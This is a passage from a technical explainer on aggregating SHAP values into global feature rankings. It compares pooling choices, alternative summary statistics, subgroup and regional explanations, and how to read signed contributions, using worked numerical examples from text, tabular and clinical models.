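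Mehradfar, Sepehri and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning*, used the score in a typical way, though with tabular rather than sequence models. They used 808 features of 476 formulations to predict whether lipid nanoparticles, the tiny fat particles that carry RNA drugs, accumulate mainly in the liver. They trained a logistic regression and two ensembles of decision trees, computed mean absolute SHAP values on the held-out fifth of the data, and merged the three rankings into one. Properties of the ionizable lipid, one of the ingredients, dominated the merged ranking. In the tree models, the top 20 features alone preserved nearly all the predictive information.

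The result for the top 20 is the stronger evidence that the ranking found useful features, because it is based on how well the models predict. The dominance of the ionizable lipid is harder to interpret, because a mean absolute SHAP value depends on the data as well as the model. The dataset contains 307 different ionizable lipids but only two options for the sterol, another ingredient. If nearly all the formulations use the same sterol, its properties can have only small mean absolute SHAP values, however much the choice of sterol matters in the body.

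Merging rankings, as Mehradfar and colleagues did, also avoids averaging scores in different units. SHAP values are usually in log odds for a logistic regression and in probabilities for a random forest, so an average of the raw scores would have no clear meaning.

### Probabilities and log odds can rank features differently

Converting probabilities to percentages multiplies every SHAP value by 100, which doesn't change the ranking. A conversion to log odds can reorder the features because it enlarges some changes in probability more than others.

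Suppose one feature typically raises a prediction from 0.50 to 0.60, and another raises predictions that are already high from 0.980 to 0.995. The features score 0.10 and 0.015 in probability, but 0.41 and 1.40 in log odds, so their order reverses. Both rankings are correct. The first feature matters to a hospital that calls a doctor when the risk passes 0.55, while the second may matter more to someone studying what the model treats as strong evidence.

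The order can also change within a single prediction. In the sentence "im grabbing a minute to post i feel greedy wrong", SHAP's emotion notebook gives these values for anger:

| Word | Probability | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| greedy | 0.555 | 4.816 |
| wrong | 0.169 | 0.408 |
| grabbing | 0.025 | 0.578 |

"Wrong" ranks well above "grabbing" in probability but below it in log odds, likely because probabilities cannot exceed 1. Once "greedy" is known, the probability of anger is probably already close to 1, so a word added later can barely raise it. The same word can still raise the log odds, which have no upper limit.

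This example covers only one sentence, and its values are approximate. A second plot in the notebook shows the same sentence and class, again in probability, with values of 0.118 for "wrong" and 0.070 for "grabbing". The order is the same, but the gap is only a third as large. The notebook doesn't explain the difference. For words with values this small, the calculation seems uncertain by about 0.05.

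Explanations of language models often use log probability instead. Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* describes a positive token value as an increase in the log probability of the output, compared with a baseline in which the token is missing or replaced. On this scale, a rise from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as a rise from 0.4 to 0.8, because both double the probability and so add about 0.69 to its log. Words that made a very unlikely output slightly less unlikely can therefore strongly affect a ranking averaged over many outputs.

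With several classes, there is also one ranking per class. Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, another software library's documentation, gives an example with three classes and four features. Feature "a" ranks first for one class, with 0.72, and last for another, with 0.13. In the library's combined ranking, which apparently adds up the class scores, it ranks first with 1.68. Reading only the combined ranking would mislead someone about the class where "a" ranks last.

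### Adding up a channel before or after removing the signs

If the players are cells, a channel such as heart rate has a SHAP value at every hour, and the analyst has to reduce these to one score. There are two ways to do it with the same values. Writing $\phi_{ict}$ for the value of channel $c$ at step $t$ in input $i$, they are

$$I_c^{\text{abs first}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \sum_t |\phi_{ict}|, \qquad I_c^{\text{sum first}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \Bigl|\sum_t \phi_{ict}\Bigr|.$$

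If heart rate has SHAP values of +0.3 at one hour and −0.3 at another, it scores 0.6 when the analyst takes absolute values before adding and 0 when the analyst adds first. Taking absolute values first never gives a lower score than adding first.

Making the whole channel one player can give yet another answer. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the two heart-rate readings and $o$ an oxygen reading, all equal to 1 with a baseline of 0, and let the model be

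$$f = 0.1\,h_1 - 0.5\,h_2 + 0.6\,h_1 h_2 o.$$

When the players are cells, each reading gets a third of the joint effect of 0.6, so $h_1$ receives 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 and $h_2$ receives −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3. When heart rate is a single player, it gets half of the joint effect, so its value is 0.1 − 0.5 + 0.3 = −0.1 and its score is 0.1. Heart rate has now scored 0.6, 0 and 0.1 for the same prediction.

A feature's SHAP values at neighbouring time steps often have opposite signs when a model responds to change. Suppose a model adds 0.01 to the predicted risk for each beat per minute that the heart rate has risen since the previous hour, and the baseline is 80 beats per minute at both hours. For a patient whose heart rate stays at 120, the later reading gets +0.4 and the earlier one −0.4. For a patient whose heart rate climbs from 80 to 120, the later reading gets +0.4 and the earlier one 0. Summing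 the values before taking the absolute value gives the first patient a score of 0 and the second 0.4, which matches the total effect of heart rate on each prediction. Taking absolute values before summing gives the first patient 0.8 and the second 0.4, even though heart rate raised only the second patient's predicted risk.

Adding first is therefore the better default for ranking channels. The abs-first score is still useful when single bad readings are a concern. For the steady patient, replacing either reading with the baseline would shift the risk by 0.4, and the sum-first score of 0 does not show this.

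Estimation error is another reason to add a channel's SHAP values before taking the absolute value. If a channel has no effect, but KernelSHAP's estimate for each of its 24 hourly cells is off by 0.005 on average, the absolute values add up to 0.12. If the errors are independent and as often positive as negative, most of them cancel when added first, leaving about 0.025. A channel with more readings gets more of this spurious importance, even if the model ignores it.

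The same choice arises when a single variable occupies several columns. A model of bank events may store the event type as separate yes-or-no columns for logins, payments and enrolments. The R function *collapse_shap* adds the SHAP values of such columns together, so an analyst can do this before computing mean absolute values. Mehradfar and colleagues similarly merged each feature with the extra column that marked its missing values, but it is unclear from their description whether they did so before or after taking absolute values.

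### Pooling the occurrences of a word

In a spreadsheet, every feature occurs exactly once per row, so dividing its total absolute SHAP value by the number of rows or by the number of occurrences gives the same average, and ranking features by sum or by average gives the same order. In text, a word may occur nine times in one review and never in the next thousand, so averaging over occurrences can produce a very different ranking from averaging over reviews.

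SHAP's *text plot*, a notebook in the library's documentation, computes SHAP values for ten film reviews and pools them by token type. Summing the absolute values makes "a" look very important, partly because it is so common. The notebook then uses the largest absolute value instead, and warns that the choice of summary can make a big difference.

The summaries can differ widely. Suppose "the" occurs 1,000 times across 200 reviews, five times in each, always with an absolute SHAP value of 0.01. "Appalling" occurs once in each of five reviews, with a value of 0.9 each time. "Turgid" occurs only once, with a value of 0.95.

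| Score | the | appalling | turgid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 4.5 | 0.95 |
| Mean per document, over all 200 | 0.05 | 0.0225 | 0.00475 |
| Mean per document that contains the word | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Mean per occurrence | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Maximum | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

The sum and the mean over all documents always give the same order because they differ only by a constant factor, and both rank "the" first. The other three scores rank "turgid" first, based on a single review. None of the five ranks "appalling" first, though most readers would probably want it there.

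The sum of absolute values is a reasonable measure of how much of the total movement in these predictions belongs to each word. If the 0.01 for "the" is real, its 1,000 small contributions do outweigh five large ones. But a value that small may be just estimation error, and taking absolute values keeps positive and negative errors from cancelling. Explaining more reviews won't help, since the sum for "the" grows along with the others.

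For long texts, SHAP's Partition explainer often leaves a whole phrase undivided to save model runs. When the library pools values by token type, it splits the phrase's value equally among its tokens. One of the film reviews contains the sentence "Its not The Fisher King, but its not crap, either." It has 13 tokens and a joint value of +0.977 in log odds, so each token gets 0.075. "Crap" and the commas therefore enter the global summary as equally positive. In "Many of the jokes fall flat", the words "flat" and "of" both receive −0.111.

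Dividing a passage's SHAP value equally among its tokens keeps the total correct, but it shifts credit from the words that influenced the prediction to the filler around them. The size of the shift depends on how finely the explainer divided the text, and so on how many model runs the analyst allowed. In another of the reviews, one undivided passage has 82 tokens. Two people explaining the same model on the same reviews could get different word rankings because one allowed more model runs.

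SHAP's documentation lists a mean among the operations for collapsing a table of values, but doesn't specify whether the mean for pooled tokens divides by occurrences or by documents. A small test can settle this for any version of the library. For example, if only one of two texts contains a certain word, and the word appears there three times with a value of 0.2 each time, the mean is 0.2 per occurrence, 0.3 over both texts, and 0.6 over texts that contain the word. The library records the operations applied to a table and uses them to label the axes of its plots, so a reader can often tell a sum from a maximum.

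### Which average finds the words that matter

van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, compared several ways of pooling by experiment. They call their approach GALE. Their word scores came from LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to a classifier's behaviour on altered copies of one text and uses the coefficients as scores. The pooling problem is the same as with SHAP, and they point out that their formulas apply to SHAP values too.

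LIME's inventors had proposed a global score for words, the square root of the summed absolute values. Writing $W_{ij}$ for the score of word $j$ in document $i$, van der Linden and colleagues compared it with an average over the documents in which the word has a nonzero score:

$$I_j^{\text{root}} = \sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}, \qquad I_j^{\text{avg}} = \frac{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}{\#\{i : W_{ij} \neq 0\}}.$$

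The square root shortens the long bars but doesn't change their order, so the root score ranks words exactly as the sum does.

They also proposed a third score, for classifiers with many classes. It begins with how a word's importance spreads over the classes. If $p_{cj}$ is the root score of word $j$ among documents assigned to class $c$, divided by the total of its root scores over all classes, the spread is the entropy

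$$H_j = -\sum_c p_{cj} \ln p_{cj}.$$

The entropy is 0 for a word that matters in one class only, and reaches $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ for a word that matters equally in 20 classes. The final score shrinks the root score accordingly:

$$I_j^{\text{hom}} = \left(1 - \frac{H_j - H_{\min}}{H_{\max} - H_{\min}}\right) I_j^{\text{root}}.$$

The word with the most even spread scores zero. This score should move "the" far down the ranking, but not "goalie". A rare word also has low entropy, but its root score is already small, so it doesn't reach the top of the ranking.

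Van der Linden and colleagues tried the three scores on two neural networks. One was a recurrent network that sorted 3,000 sentences from film, product and restaurant reviews into positive and negative, with an accuracy of 0.85. The other was a convolutional network, which detects short local patterns, and it sorted about 20,000 newsgroup posts into 20 topics with an accuracy of around 0.75. To test a ranking, they removed words from each test document in the order of the ranking and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell. The result is an average over the steps,

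$$\text{AOPC}(K) = \frac{1}{K+1}\Bigl\langle \sum_{k=0}^{K} \bigl[f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\bigr] \Bigr\rangle,$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the document without its $k$ highest-ranked words and the angle brackets average over documents. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6 after one removal and to 0.5 after two, then AOPC(2) is (0 + 0.3 + 0.4)/3, or about 0.23.

Removing words by root score worked only slightly better than removing them at random, and no better for the first few words. The plain average and the entropy-weighted score both did clearly better, with the plain average slightly ahead on the review sentences and the entropy-weighted score ahead on the newsgroups. The lists of the top ten words per topic also favored the alternatives, since only the root score's lists included common words and punctuation marks.

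This is good evidence against ranking words by their sum, at least when the aim is to find the words that determine predictions for individual documents. It is weaker evidence for the plain average, because the test removes each document's own highest-ranked words. A word that occurs only once in the dataset can still be removed from the one document that contains it, so the test never penalizes a word for being rare.

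### Correcting for frequent, weak words

Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, changed this part of the test, and the plain average did badly. They removed only the top 20 words for the whole dataset, so documents without any of those words stayed the same. Removing rare words changes few documents and therefore barely affects the result, however strong each word's effect is where it occurs. The two papers also used different local scores and different models, but the change in the test is enough to explain why they disagree about the average.

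Mor and colleagues worked with Anchor, a method that labels each word in a text as an anchor or not. A word is an anchor if the classifier's decision nearly always stays the same when that word is kept and other words are changed at random. Some of these labels are wrong, and a very common word will receive many wrong ones.

Their correction assumes that a document's words come from two distributions. Words in non-anchor positions come from a background distribution $p$. Words in anchor positions come from a distribution $q$ of truly influential words with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise from the background, which accounts for the false verdicts. The ranking uses $q$. If $a_w$ is word $w$'s share of all anchors in a class and $b_w$ its share of all non-anchors, the estimate is

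$$\tilde q_w = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,a_w - \left(\frac{1}{\alpha} - 1\right) b_w.$$

Mor and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which makes this simply $2a_w - b_w$. A further smoothing step removes negative values without changing the order. The three words from before show what the formula does, with invented counts for a dataset of 10,000 anchors and 200,000 non-anchors:

| Word | Times an anchor | Times not an anchor | Root score | Average | Corrected score |
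|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 300 | 12,000 | 17.3 | 0.02 | 0 |
| appalling | 100 | 20 | 10.0 | 0.83 | 0.0199 |
| turgid | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.0002 |

"The" makes up 3 percent of the anchors but 6 percent of the other words. False verdicts alone would produce this pattern, and the word's score drops to zero. "Appalling" finally comes first, while "turgid" has a perfect record but only one anchor.

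The experiments used four sets of short texts, two of tweets sorted by sentiment and two of Amazon reviews sorted into spam and genuine. The main results are for DeBERTa, a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. The corrected score always had the steepest start on the removal test, but the root score and the entropy-weighted score performed about as well overall, so the results give little reason to prefer the correction.

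Mor and colleagues base their argument on the word lists instead. For genuine toy reviews, the plain average ranked odd words such as "narrower", "tipping" and "mouths" highly. The root score's top ten included "it", "the", "to", "this" and "was". The corrected list included "disappointment", "broke", "waste" and "price", although it still contained "but", "it" and "would". In the tweets about the coronavirus pandemic, the root score ranked "corona" among the top 20 words for positive sentiment, but the word fell to position 752 after the correction.

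Mor and colleagues also checked that the chosen words sway the classifier. Adding the sentence "It is just a small item" to every spam review of toys lowered accuracy by 60 percent, compared with 8 percent when "usual" replaced "small". But they wrote the sentences by hand. The check also supports both lists, because "small" is in the root score's top ten as well.

Their work on speed may matter more for SHAP, where the computing time needed to explain thousands of texts is a serious obstacle. Running Anchor directly on 10,000 documents took almost two days. Several shortcuts, including requiring less certainty about each anchor and not scoring words that occur fewer than five times, cut this to minutes. The shortened versions generally shared around 80 percent of their top words with the full one. Requiring less certainty even improved the results in most tests. If the same holds for SHAP,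 an analyst with limited computing time might do better to explain many texts roughly than a few precisely, but Mor and colleagues left other explanation methods to future work.

The correction can't be applied directly to SHAP values, because it counts yes-or-no verdicts and SHAP values are continuous. An analyst would have to choose a threshold above which a value counts as a yes, and the ranking would then depend on that threshold. A simpler remedy is to rank words by their mean per occurrence, leave out those below a minimum count, and print the count beside each bar. In the film-review example, a minimum of five excludes "turgid", and "appalling" ranks above "the", with a mean of 0.9 compared with 0.01.

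## What an average conceals

However an analyst pools SHAP values, the result is one number per feature, and very different sets of values can produce the same number. Suppose a hospital model predicts the risk of deterioration for 1,000 patients. A rare drug raises the prediction by 0.50 for the 20 patients who take it and has no effect on the other 980. Temperature moves the prediction by 0.01 for every patient, up for half of them and down for the rest. The mean absolute SHAP values are

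$$\frac{20 \times 0.50}{1000} = 0.01 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1000 \times 0.01}{1000} = 0.01.$$

The two bars are equally long, although the drug matters greatly to 2 percent of patients and temperature matters very little to anyone.

The SHAP value of zero for the 980 patients assumes baseline SHAP, with "no drug" as the baseline. With interventional SHAP, the background data include the patients who take the drug, so the base value includes 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.01 of risk from the drug. If the drug's effect adds to the others, patients who take it get +0.49 and everyone else gets −0.01. The drug's score rises to about 0.02, and half of that comes from patients who don't take it.

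### Four rankings of the same features

Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, compared the mean absolute value with three other ways to summarize a feature's SHAP values. The range is the largest value minus the smallest, with signs kept. The typical range is the 95th percentile minus the 5th, which leaves out the extremes. The frequency in the top three is the share of cases in which the feature has one of the three largest absolute values. For the invented hospital features, assuming that three other vital signs contribute about 0.1 each for every patient, the four statistics are:

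| Statistic | Rare drug | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Range | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Typical range | 0 | 0.02 |
| Frequency in the top three | 2% | 0% |

The typical range leaves out the drug's effect, as it does any effect that occurs in fewer than 5 percent of cases and is always in the same direction.

Okeson and colleagues applied the statistics to two models of tabular data. One used the Adult dataset, from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people had extremely large losses. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute value (0.73) but was in the top three for only 20 percent of people. Hours worked per week had a lower mean absolute value (0.43) but was in the top three for 34 percent. A reader of the standard chart would probably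 assume that capital gain mattered for more people's predictions than working hours did.

The other model predicted the risk of death from NHANES, an American health survey. Red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count also ranked high by typical range. The effect of the red cell count may therefore come from a few outliers.

The range and the top-three frequency also have weaknesses. A feature that adds 0.3 to every prediction has a range of zero. The range can't shrink as an analyst explains more cases, so it is hard to compare between datasets of different sizes. One bad KernelSHAP estimate can also determine it. How often a feature ranks in the top three depends on the choice of players. If an analyst divides heart rate into 24 hourly cells, each cell is less likely to reach the top three than the whole channel was.

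In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) studied reward models, which score a chatbot's responses so that developers can train it to give better ones. They fitted a small neural network to predict how reliably a reward model picks the response that people preferred, using features of each pair of responses, and computed SHAP values for this network. One feature, which recorded whether the responses differed in whether they broke a safety policy, was active in only 0.57 percent of pairs, and its mean absolute SHAP value rounded to 0.00.

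Verhoeven and colleagues considered the mean absolute value inappropriate for such features and added the harmonic mean rank,

$$\text{HMR}_j = \left(\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i} \frac{1}{r_{ij}}\right)^{-1},$$

where $r_{ij}$ is feature $j$'s rank by absolute SHAP value in pair $i$, and the sum covers only the $n_j$ pairs in which the feature is active. The best possible score is 1. For pairs that the reward model had seen in training, the safety feature scored 2.83, close to the strongest features. Rarity alone doesn't produce a good score, since a flag for non-English responses, active in 1.23 percent of pairs, scored 43.78.

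The harmonic mean gives most weight to the best ranks. A feature that ranks 1st in one pair and 100th in another scores 1.98, although its ordinary average rank is 50.5. A score of 2.83 could therefore mean that the safety feature usually ranks about third, or that it ranks first in a third of its pairs and near the bottom in the others.

### How developers used the rankings

In the summer of 2020, Okeson and colleagues also interviewed ten machine-learning developers from fields such as medicine, finance and retail about explanation tools in general. Nine had used SHAP, and all ten used the standard ranking by mean absolute value. They used it to get an overall sense of a model, check that it relied on reasonable features, choose features for closer study and explain the model to others. Many already knew that the average had problems. One called ranking features "somewhat arbitrary", and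 some pointed out that the average undervalues rare features with large effects.

Seven of the ten took part in a second interview of about an hour. They first saw the standard ranking with plots of the individual SHAP values. They described what the model had learned, how they would explain it to someone outside the field, and what they would do next to debug it. They then answered the same questions with the other three rankings added.

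Five of the seven participants looked for features whose position changed between rankings and tried to find out why. One concluded that outliers had pushed capital gain into the top three by mean absolute value. Another checked diastolic blood pressure and found patients with recorded values below 20, which are probably missing or mistyped entries. Three participants, including two of these five, looked for agreement between the rankings and trusted a feature more if it ranked high in several of them.

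The additional rankings also made participants less certain. At first, most described the model by its top few features. After seeing four rankings, they began to doubt those descriptions, and one no longer knew which chart to trust. Okeson and colleagues had hoped for this effect because they believed the standard chart made people overconfident. However, they didn't measure whether the second set of answers was more accurate, so it is unclear whether the added doubt was warranted.

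The study is also too small to show how common these reactions are. All seven participants were experienced users, and all saw the standard ranking first, so some of their second thoughts may have come from answering the same questions twice. The researchers had also listed possible uses for each ranking, and participants mostly followed these suggestions. The bugs and outliers they found are better evidence, since they show that comparing rankings can help users find specific problems in the data. It is unknown whether this would work as well for thousands of words.

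### Beeswarm plots

A beeswarm plot shows individual SHAP values. As the SHAP documentation page *beeswarm plot* explains, each feature has a row, and each case is a dot in that row. The dot's horizontal position shows the SHAP value, and its colour shows the feature's value. Dots pile up where many cases have similar SHAP values. The rare drug would appear as a thick pile at zero with 20 dots far to the right, while temperature would form two piles close to zero.

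Lundberg and colleagues recommended plots with a dot for each person because a bar combines an effect's size with how common it is. In their model of mortality, many medical tests had a long tail of dots to the right, meaning that an abnormal result could greatly raise a person's predicted risk but no result lowered it by a comparable amount. Some tests with short bars were therefore extremely important to the predictions for a few people.

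A beeswarm plot can still leave out rare features that strongly affect a few individuals. By default it shows ten rows, ordered by mean absolute value, so a rare feature in 30th place doesn't appear. The documentation suggests sorting by the largest absolute value to find such features. Even a complete plot may not change how people read a ranking. The seven developers had a beeswarm plot from the start, but most still concentrated on the features at the top of the bar chart.

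Colour is also harder to use for sequences. A 24-hour heart-rate channel has no single value to determine a dot's colour, and using the average reading would hide the difference between a steady heart rate and a sudden rise. In a row for a token type, every dot stands for the same word, so colour can show something else, such as the word's position in the text.

### Separate averages for subgroups

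Another option is to keep the bars but calculate them separately for different groups. In an example from SHAP's *bar plot*, each feature in the Adult data has one bar for men and one for women. The library can also form the groups automatically, using a decision tree to separate cases with different SHAP values. With two groups, it splits the Adult data into low and high values of capital gain, the feature that Okeson and colleagues found important for only a minority.

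For sequence models, length is often a useful way to divide the data. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 hospital patients have short stays and 100 have long ones, with these mean absolute values:

| Channel | Short stays | Long stays | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.055 |
| Heart rate | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.048 |

Oxygen ranks first overall, but heart rate is 30 times as important as oxygen for long stays. Each overall score averages the group scores, weighted by the number of patients in each group, so the ranking depends on the mix of patients. If 200 of the patients had long stays, heart rate would rank above oxygen, 0.076 to 0.050, even with the same model.

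Text length can also affect SHAP values, because the values for a text's words add up to the difference between the prediction and the base value. If a classifier's prediction is 0.4 above the base value for both a four-word message and a 200-word review, the average SHAP value per word is 0.1 in the message and 0.002 in the review. A word that occurs mostly in short messages may therefore rank higher than an equally informative word that occurs mostly in long reviews. Comparing texts of similar length reduces this problem.

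An analyst who groups cases by class has to choose between the predicted class and the true class. Grouping by predicted class shows, for example, which features the model relied on when it raised fraud alerts, whether or not the alerts were correct. Comparing correct alerts with false ones can then show which features contributed more to the false alerts.

The important groups aren't always known beforehand. Lundberg and colleagues clustered people by their SHAP values to find groups with similar risks for similar reasons. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) tested this idea on simulated data in which one class contained two hidden subgroups. In one subgroup, Feature 0 had a positive average SHAP value and Feature 1 a negative one, and in the other the signs were reversed. The SHAP values of all three classifiers separated the two subgroups. An average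 over the whole class would have mixed these opposite patterns and described neither subgroup.

### Regional explanations and ExplainReduce

Regional explanations develop this idea further by dividing the data into regions where the model behaves similarly and explaining each region separately. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, argue that SHAP values themselves are a poor basis for finding such regions. One of their examples is a model with a switch:

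$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x_1 + x_2 & \text{if } x_6 \le 0,\\ x_3 + x_4 & \text{if } x_6 > 0.\end{cases}$$

Suppose all the features are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. When $x_6$ is negative, the model uses $x_1$ and ignores $x_3$. But in half of the orders in which features can be added, $x_3$ comes before $x_6$, when there is still an even chance that the model will use $x_3$. The SHAP value of $x_3$ is therefore $x_3/4$, while that of $x_1$ is $3x_1/4$. If $x_3 = 1$ and $x_1 = 0.2$, then $x_3$ gets a larger SHAP value (0.25) than $x_1$ (0.15), even though the model ignores $x_3$.

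Amoukou and Brunel consider this an error. It is defensible, because SHAP treats the switch as one more feature that may be unknown, and the SHAP value of $x_6$ contains a matching −0.25. However, the ranking would mislead someone who wants to know which features the model uses for this group of cases.

Amoukou and Brunel's method, R-LOCO, measures how much worse each prediction becomes without each feature, clusters cases for which the same features matter, and averages the importance scores within each cluster. On three artificial models with switches, R-LOCO identified 97, 86 and 67 percent of the relevant features, compared with 41, 30 and 44 percent for SHAP. These models suit a method that looks for regions. Amoukou and Brunel also tested R-LOCO on two real tabular datasets, Diabetes and California, by masking the features that each method ranked highest. On Diabetes, R-LOCO did better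 than all the alternatives, while averaging SHAP values within clusters did not improve on ordinary SHAP. On California, R-LOCO was best for the top three features, but another regional method was slightly better beyond those.

R-LOCO can also fail to find regions. If a model outputs $x_2$ when $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2$ when it is negative, removing either feature causes the same squared error in both regions, so the basic method can't separate them. Adding signed errors solves this example. R-LOCO also normally trains another model without each feature, which may be practical for a sequence model with 14 weather channels but not for one with 20,000 words.

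Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, look for regions in which different explanation methods agree. In their toy model, the term $3x_1x_2$ means that increasing $x_1$ raises the output when $x_2 = 1$ and lowers it when $x_2 = -1$. Splitting the data by the value of $x_2$ gives two regions in which the effect of $x_1$ is simple. They also restrict the background data to each region, whereas SHAP's subgroup charts only regroup existing values. They demonstrate the method on real datasets too.

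*ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) replaces the average with a few representative explanations. The method needs local explanations that can make predictions, such as a small linear model fitted around each case. It tries every local model on every case and counts the case as covered if the prediction is close enough to the original model's. It then selects models one at a time, taking the one that covers the most cases not yet covered. If model A covers 60 of 100 cases, model B covers 50 of the same 60, and model C covers 30 others, the method selects A and then C, which together cover 90. Other versions minimize the average error or balance error against coverage.

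Seppäläinen and colleagues tested *ExplainReduce* on twelve tabular datasets, including spam emails, simulated particle collisions and the Adult dataset. In the examples they highlight, five local models often matched the original model about as closely as the full set of 500. On Adult, however, a single linear model for the whole dataset matched the original model more closely on new cases than the full sets of local models did. Even so, it was accurate enough for only about 60 percent of cases. The method also chooses explanations without regard to where in the data they apply, so the cases each one covers may not form a group that anyone can describe. Using the method for text would require a further step, because a linear model fitted to the words of one sentence can't predict much about a sentence with different words.

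### The case for a single average

*φ-Table* (2025) notes that ranking by magnitude remains the common format for global SHAP. The format is practical because the average takes almost no time to compute once the SHAP values exist, and a reader can take in ten bars in seconds. The developers in the interviews worried about the time it would take to compare four rankings, and one said that people in industry would often skip the extra ones under pressure.

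The average is also a good first check. If a hospital model relies mainly on the patient's bed number, the standard chart will probably show it, and the developer can start fixing the model without further statistics. Sensible top ten features are weaker evidence that the model is sound, because a fault that affects 2 percent of patients may not appear there.

Averages are also less sensitive to individual errors. Among 1,000 cases, one mistaken SHAP value of 0.50 adds 0.0005 to a feature's mean absolute value but can raise its range from near zero to 0.50. An author who always reports the same average also has less freedom to choose the ranking that best supports a conclusion.

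An analyst can keep the standard chart and still look for rare effects. From the same table of SHAP values, software can compute the range of each feature's values and how often the feature ranks in the top three, then list only the features whose rank changes sharply between measures. In the Adult data, this list would include capital loss, which moves from eighth place to second, and nobody would have to read four charts to find it.

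## Reading signed contributions for class labels

A ranking by mean absolute SHAP value leaves out direction. If "refund" ranks third for a model that sorts customer messages into complaints and other mail, its rank doesn't show whether the word makes the model more or less likely to predict a complaint. The signs of the individual SHAP values show this, but they are easy to misread, and positive and negative values can cancel completely when averaged over a dataset.

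### What the sign means

A SHAP value is positive if learning the feature's value raised the output for the explained class, on average over all orders in which the features can be added, and negative if it lowered that output.

A feature can have a positive value for a class with a low predicted probability. In SHAP's emotion notebook, "feel" has a value of +0.178 for joy in the sentence "i didnt feel humiliated". The final probability of joy is still below 0.001, because "humiliated" contributes −0.395. A positive value also does not mean that the class is correct, as the +0.855 for sadness in the same sentence shows.

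The sign also doesn't show whether larger values of a feature raise the model's output for the class. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its baseline, so the sign depends on both. Suppose a linear hospital model raises a patient's predicted risk by 0.01 for each additional heartbeat per minute and lowers it by 0.02 for each additional percentage point of oxygen saturation. With baselines of 80 and 96, a patient with a heart rate of 60 and a saturation of 90 gets −0.20 for heart rate and +0.12 for oxygen. Each SHAP value has the opposite sign to the feature's weight because both measurements are below their baselines.

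Words are simpler, because a word is either present or masked. A positive value means that, on average, the class's output was higher with the word than with the mask.

With two classes, the probabilities are $p$ and $1-p$, so a feature's SHAP values for the two classes are equal in size and opposite in sign. The same is true in log odds. The two bar charts of mean absolute values are identical, and the two signed charts differ only in direction, so a reader has to know which class a signed chart explains. If a network has two outputs, the SHAP values for its raw scores need not be equal and opposite. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so the network can favour a class by raising its score or by lowering the other.

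*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) points out that when a prediction lies below the base value, the most negative features account for it. In the notebook's sentence "im grabbing a minute to post i feel greedy wrong", the probability of sadness falls from 0.153 to 0.002. "Greedy" contributes most to the fall, with −0.097, but a list sorted from the highest value to the lowest would put it last. The paper instead ranks features by absolute value. As an alternative, it describes reversing all the signs whenever the values add up to a negative total, so that a plus always means "towards this prediction". This helps with a single explanation but would be confusing in a pooled summary, where a plus for the same word could mean more sadness in one sentence and less in another.

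### One word and six classes

With more than two classes, the losses are spread over several alternatives. These are the values of "humiliated" for all six emotions:

| Class | Probability | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness | +0.855 | +6.901 |
| Joy | −0.395 | −6.736 |
| Love | −0.076 | −4.673 |
| Anger | −0.199 | −4.175 |
| Fear | −0.080 | −4.298 |
| Surprise | −0.105 | −5.187 |
| Total | 0 | −18.168 |

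The probability column adds up to zero because the six probabilities add up to one for every set of visible words. Revealing a word can only move probability from some classes to others, and an average of such moves also adds up to zero. Log odds have no fixed total, so their column doesn't add up to zero.

The negative value for anger may therefore reflect only the rise of sadness. Suppose a model with three classes gives each a raw score and converts the scores to probabilities with softmax, $p_c = e^{s_c}/\sum_k e^{s_k}$. At first all three scores are equal, so each class has a probability of 0.333. A word then adds 2 to the score for sadness and leaves the scores for anger and joy unchanged. The probability of sadness rises to 0.787, and those of anger and joy fall to 0.107 each. The word's contribution to anger is −0.227, though it provided no evidence about anger itself.

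Log odds don't remove this effect, because they compare a class with all the others combined. In the three-class example, the word's value for anger is −1.43 in log odds, even though the ratio of anger to joy is 1 both before and after the word appears.

The words of the real sentence together reduce the probability of anger from 0.279 to 0.001. Among the five emotions other than sadness, however, anger's share of the probability rises slightly, from 32 to 34 percent, and fear's share rises from 10 to 18 percent. Someone who read only the chart for fear would conclude that the sentence counts against fear, but it does so only in comparison with sadness.

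Switching between probability and log odds can also reverse a contribution's sign. In the sentence about humiliation, "didn" gets +0.028 for anger in probability and −0.138 in log odds. With baseline SHAP, adding a word to a given context moves the probability and the log odds in the same direction, so the signs can differ only if the word raises the output in some contexts and lowers it in others. For example, a word might raise a probability from 0.02 to 0.10 when it is added first and lower it from 0.90 to 0.80 when it is added after another word. The average change is −0.01 in probability but +0.44 in log odds. When the signs differ, either the word's direction depends on its context or the estimates are too noisy to show the direction.

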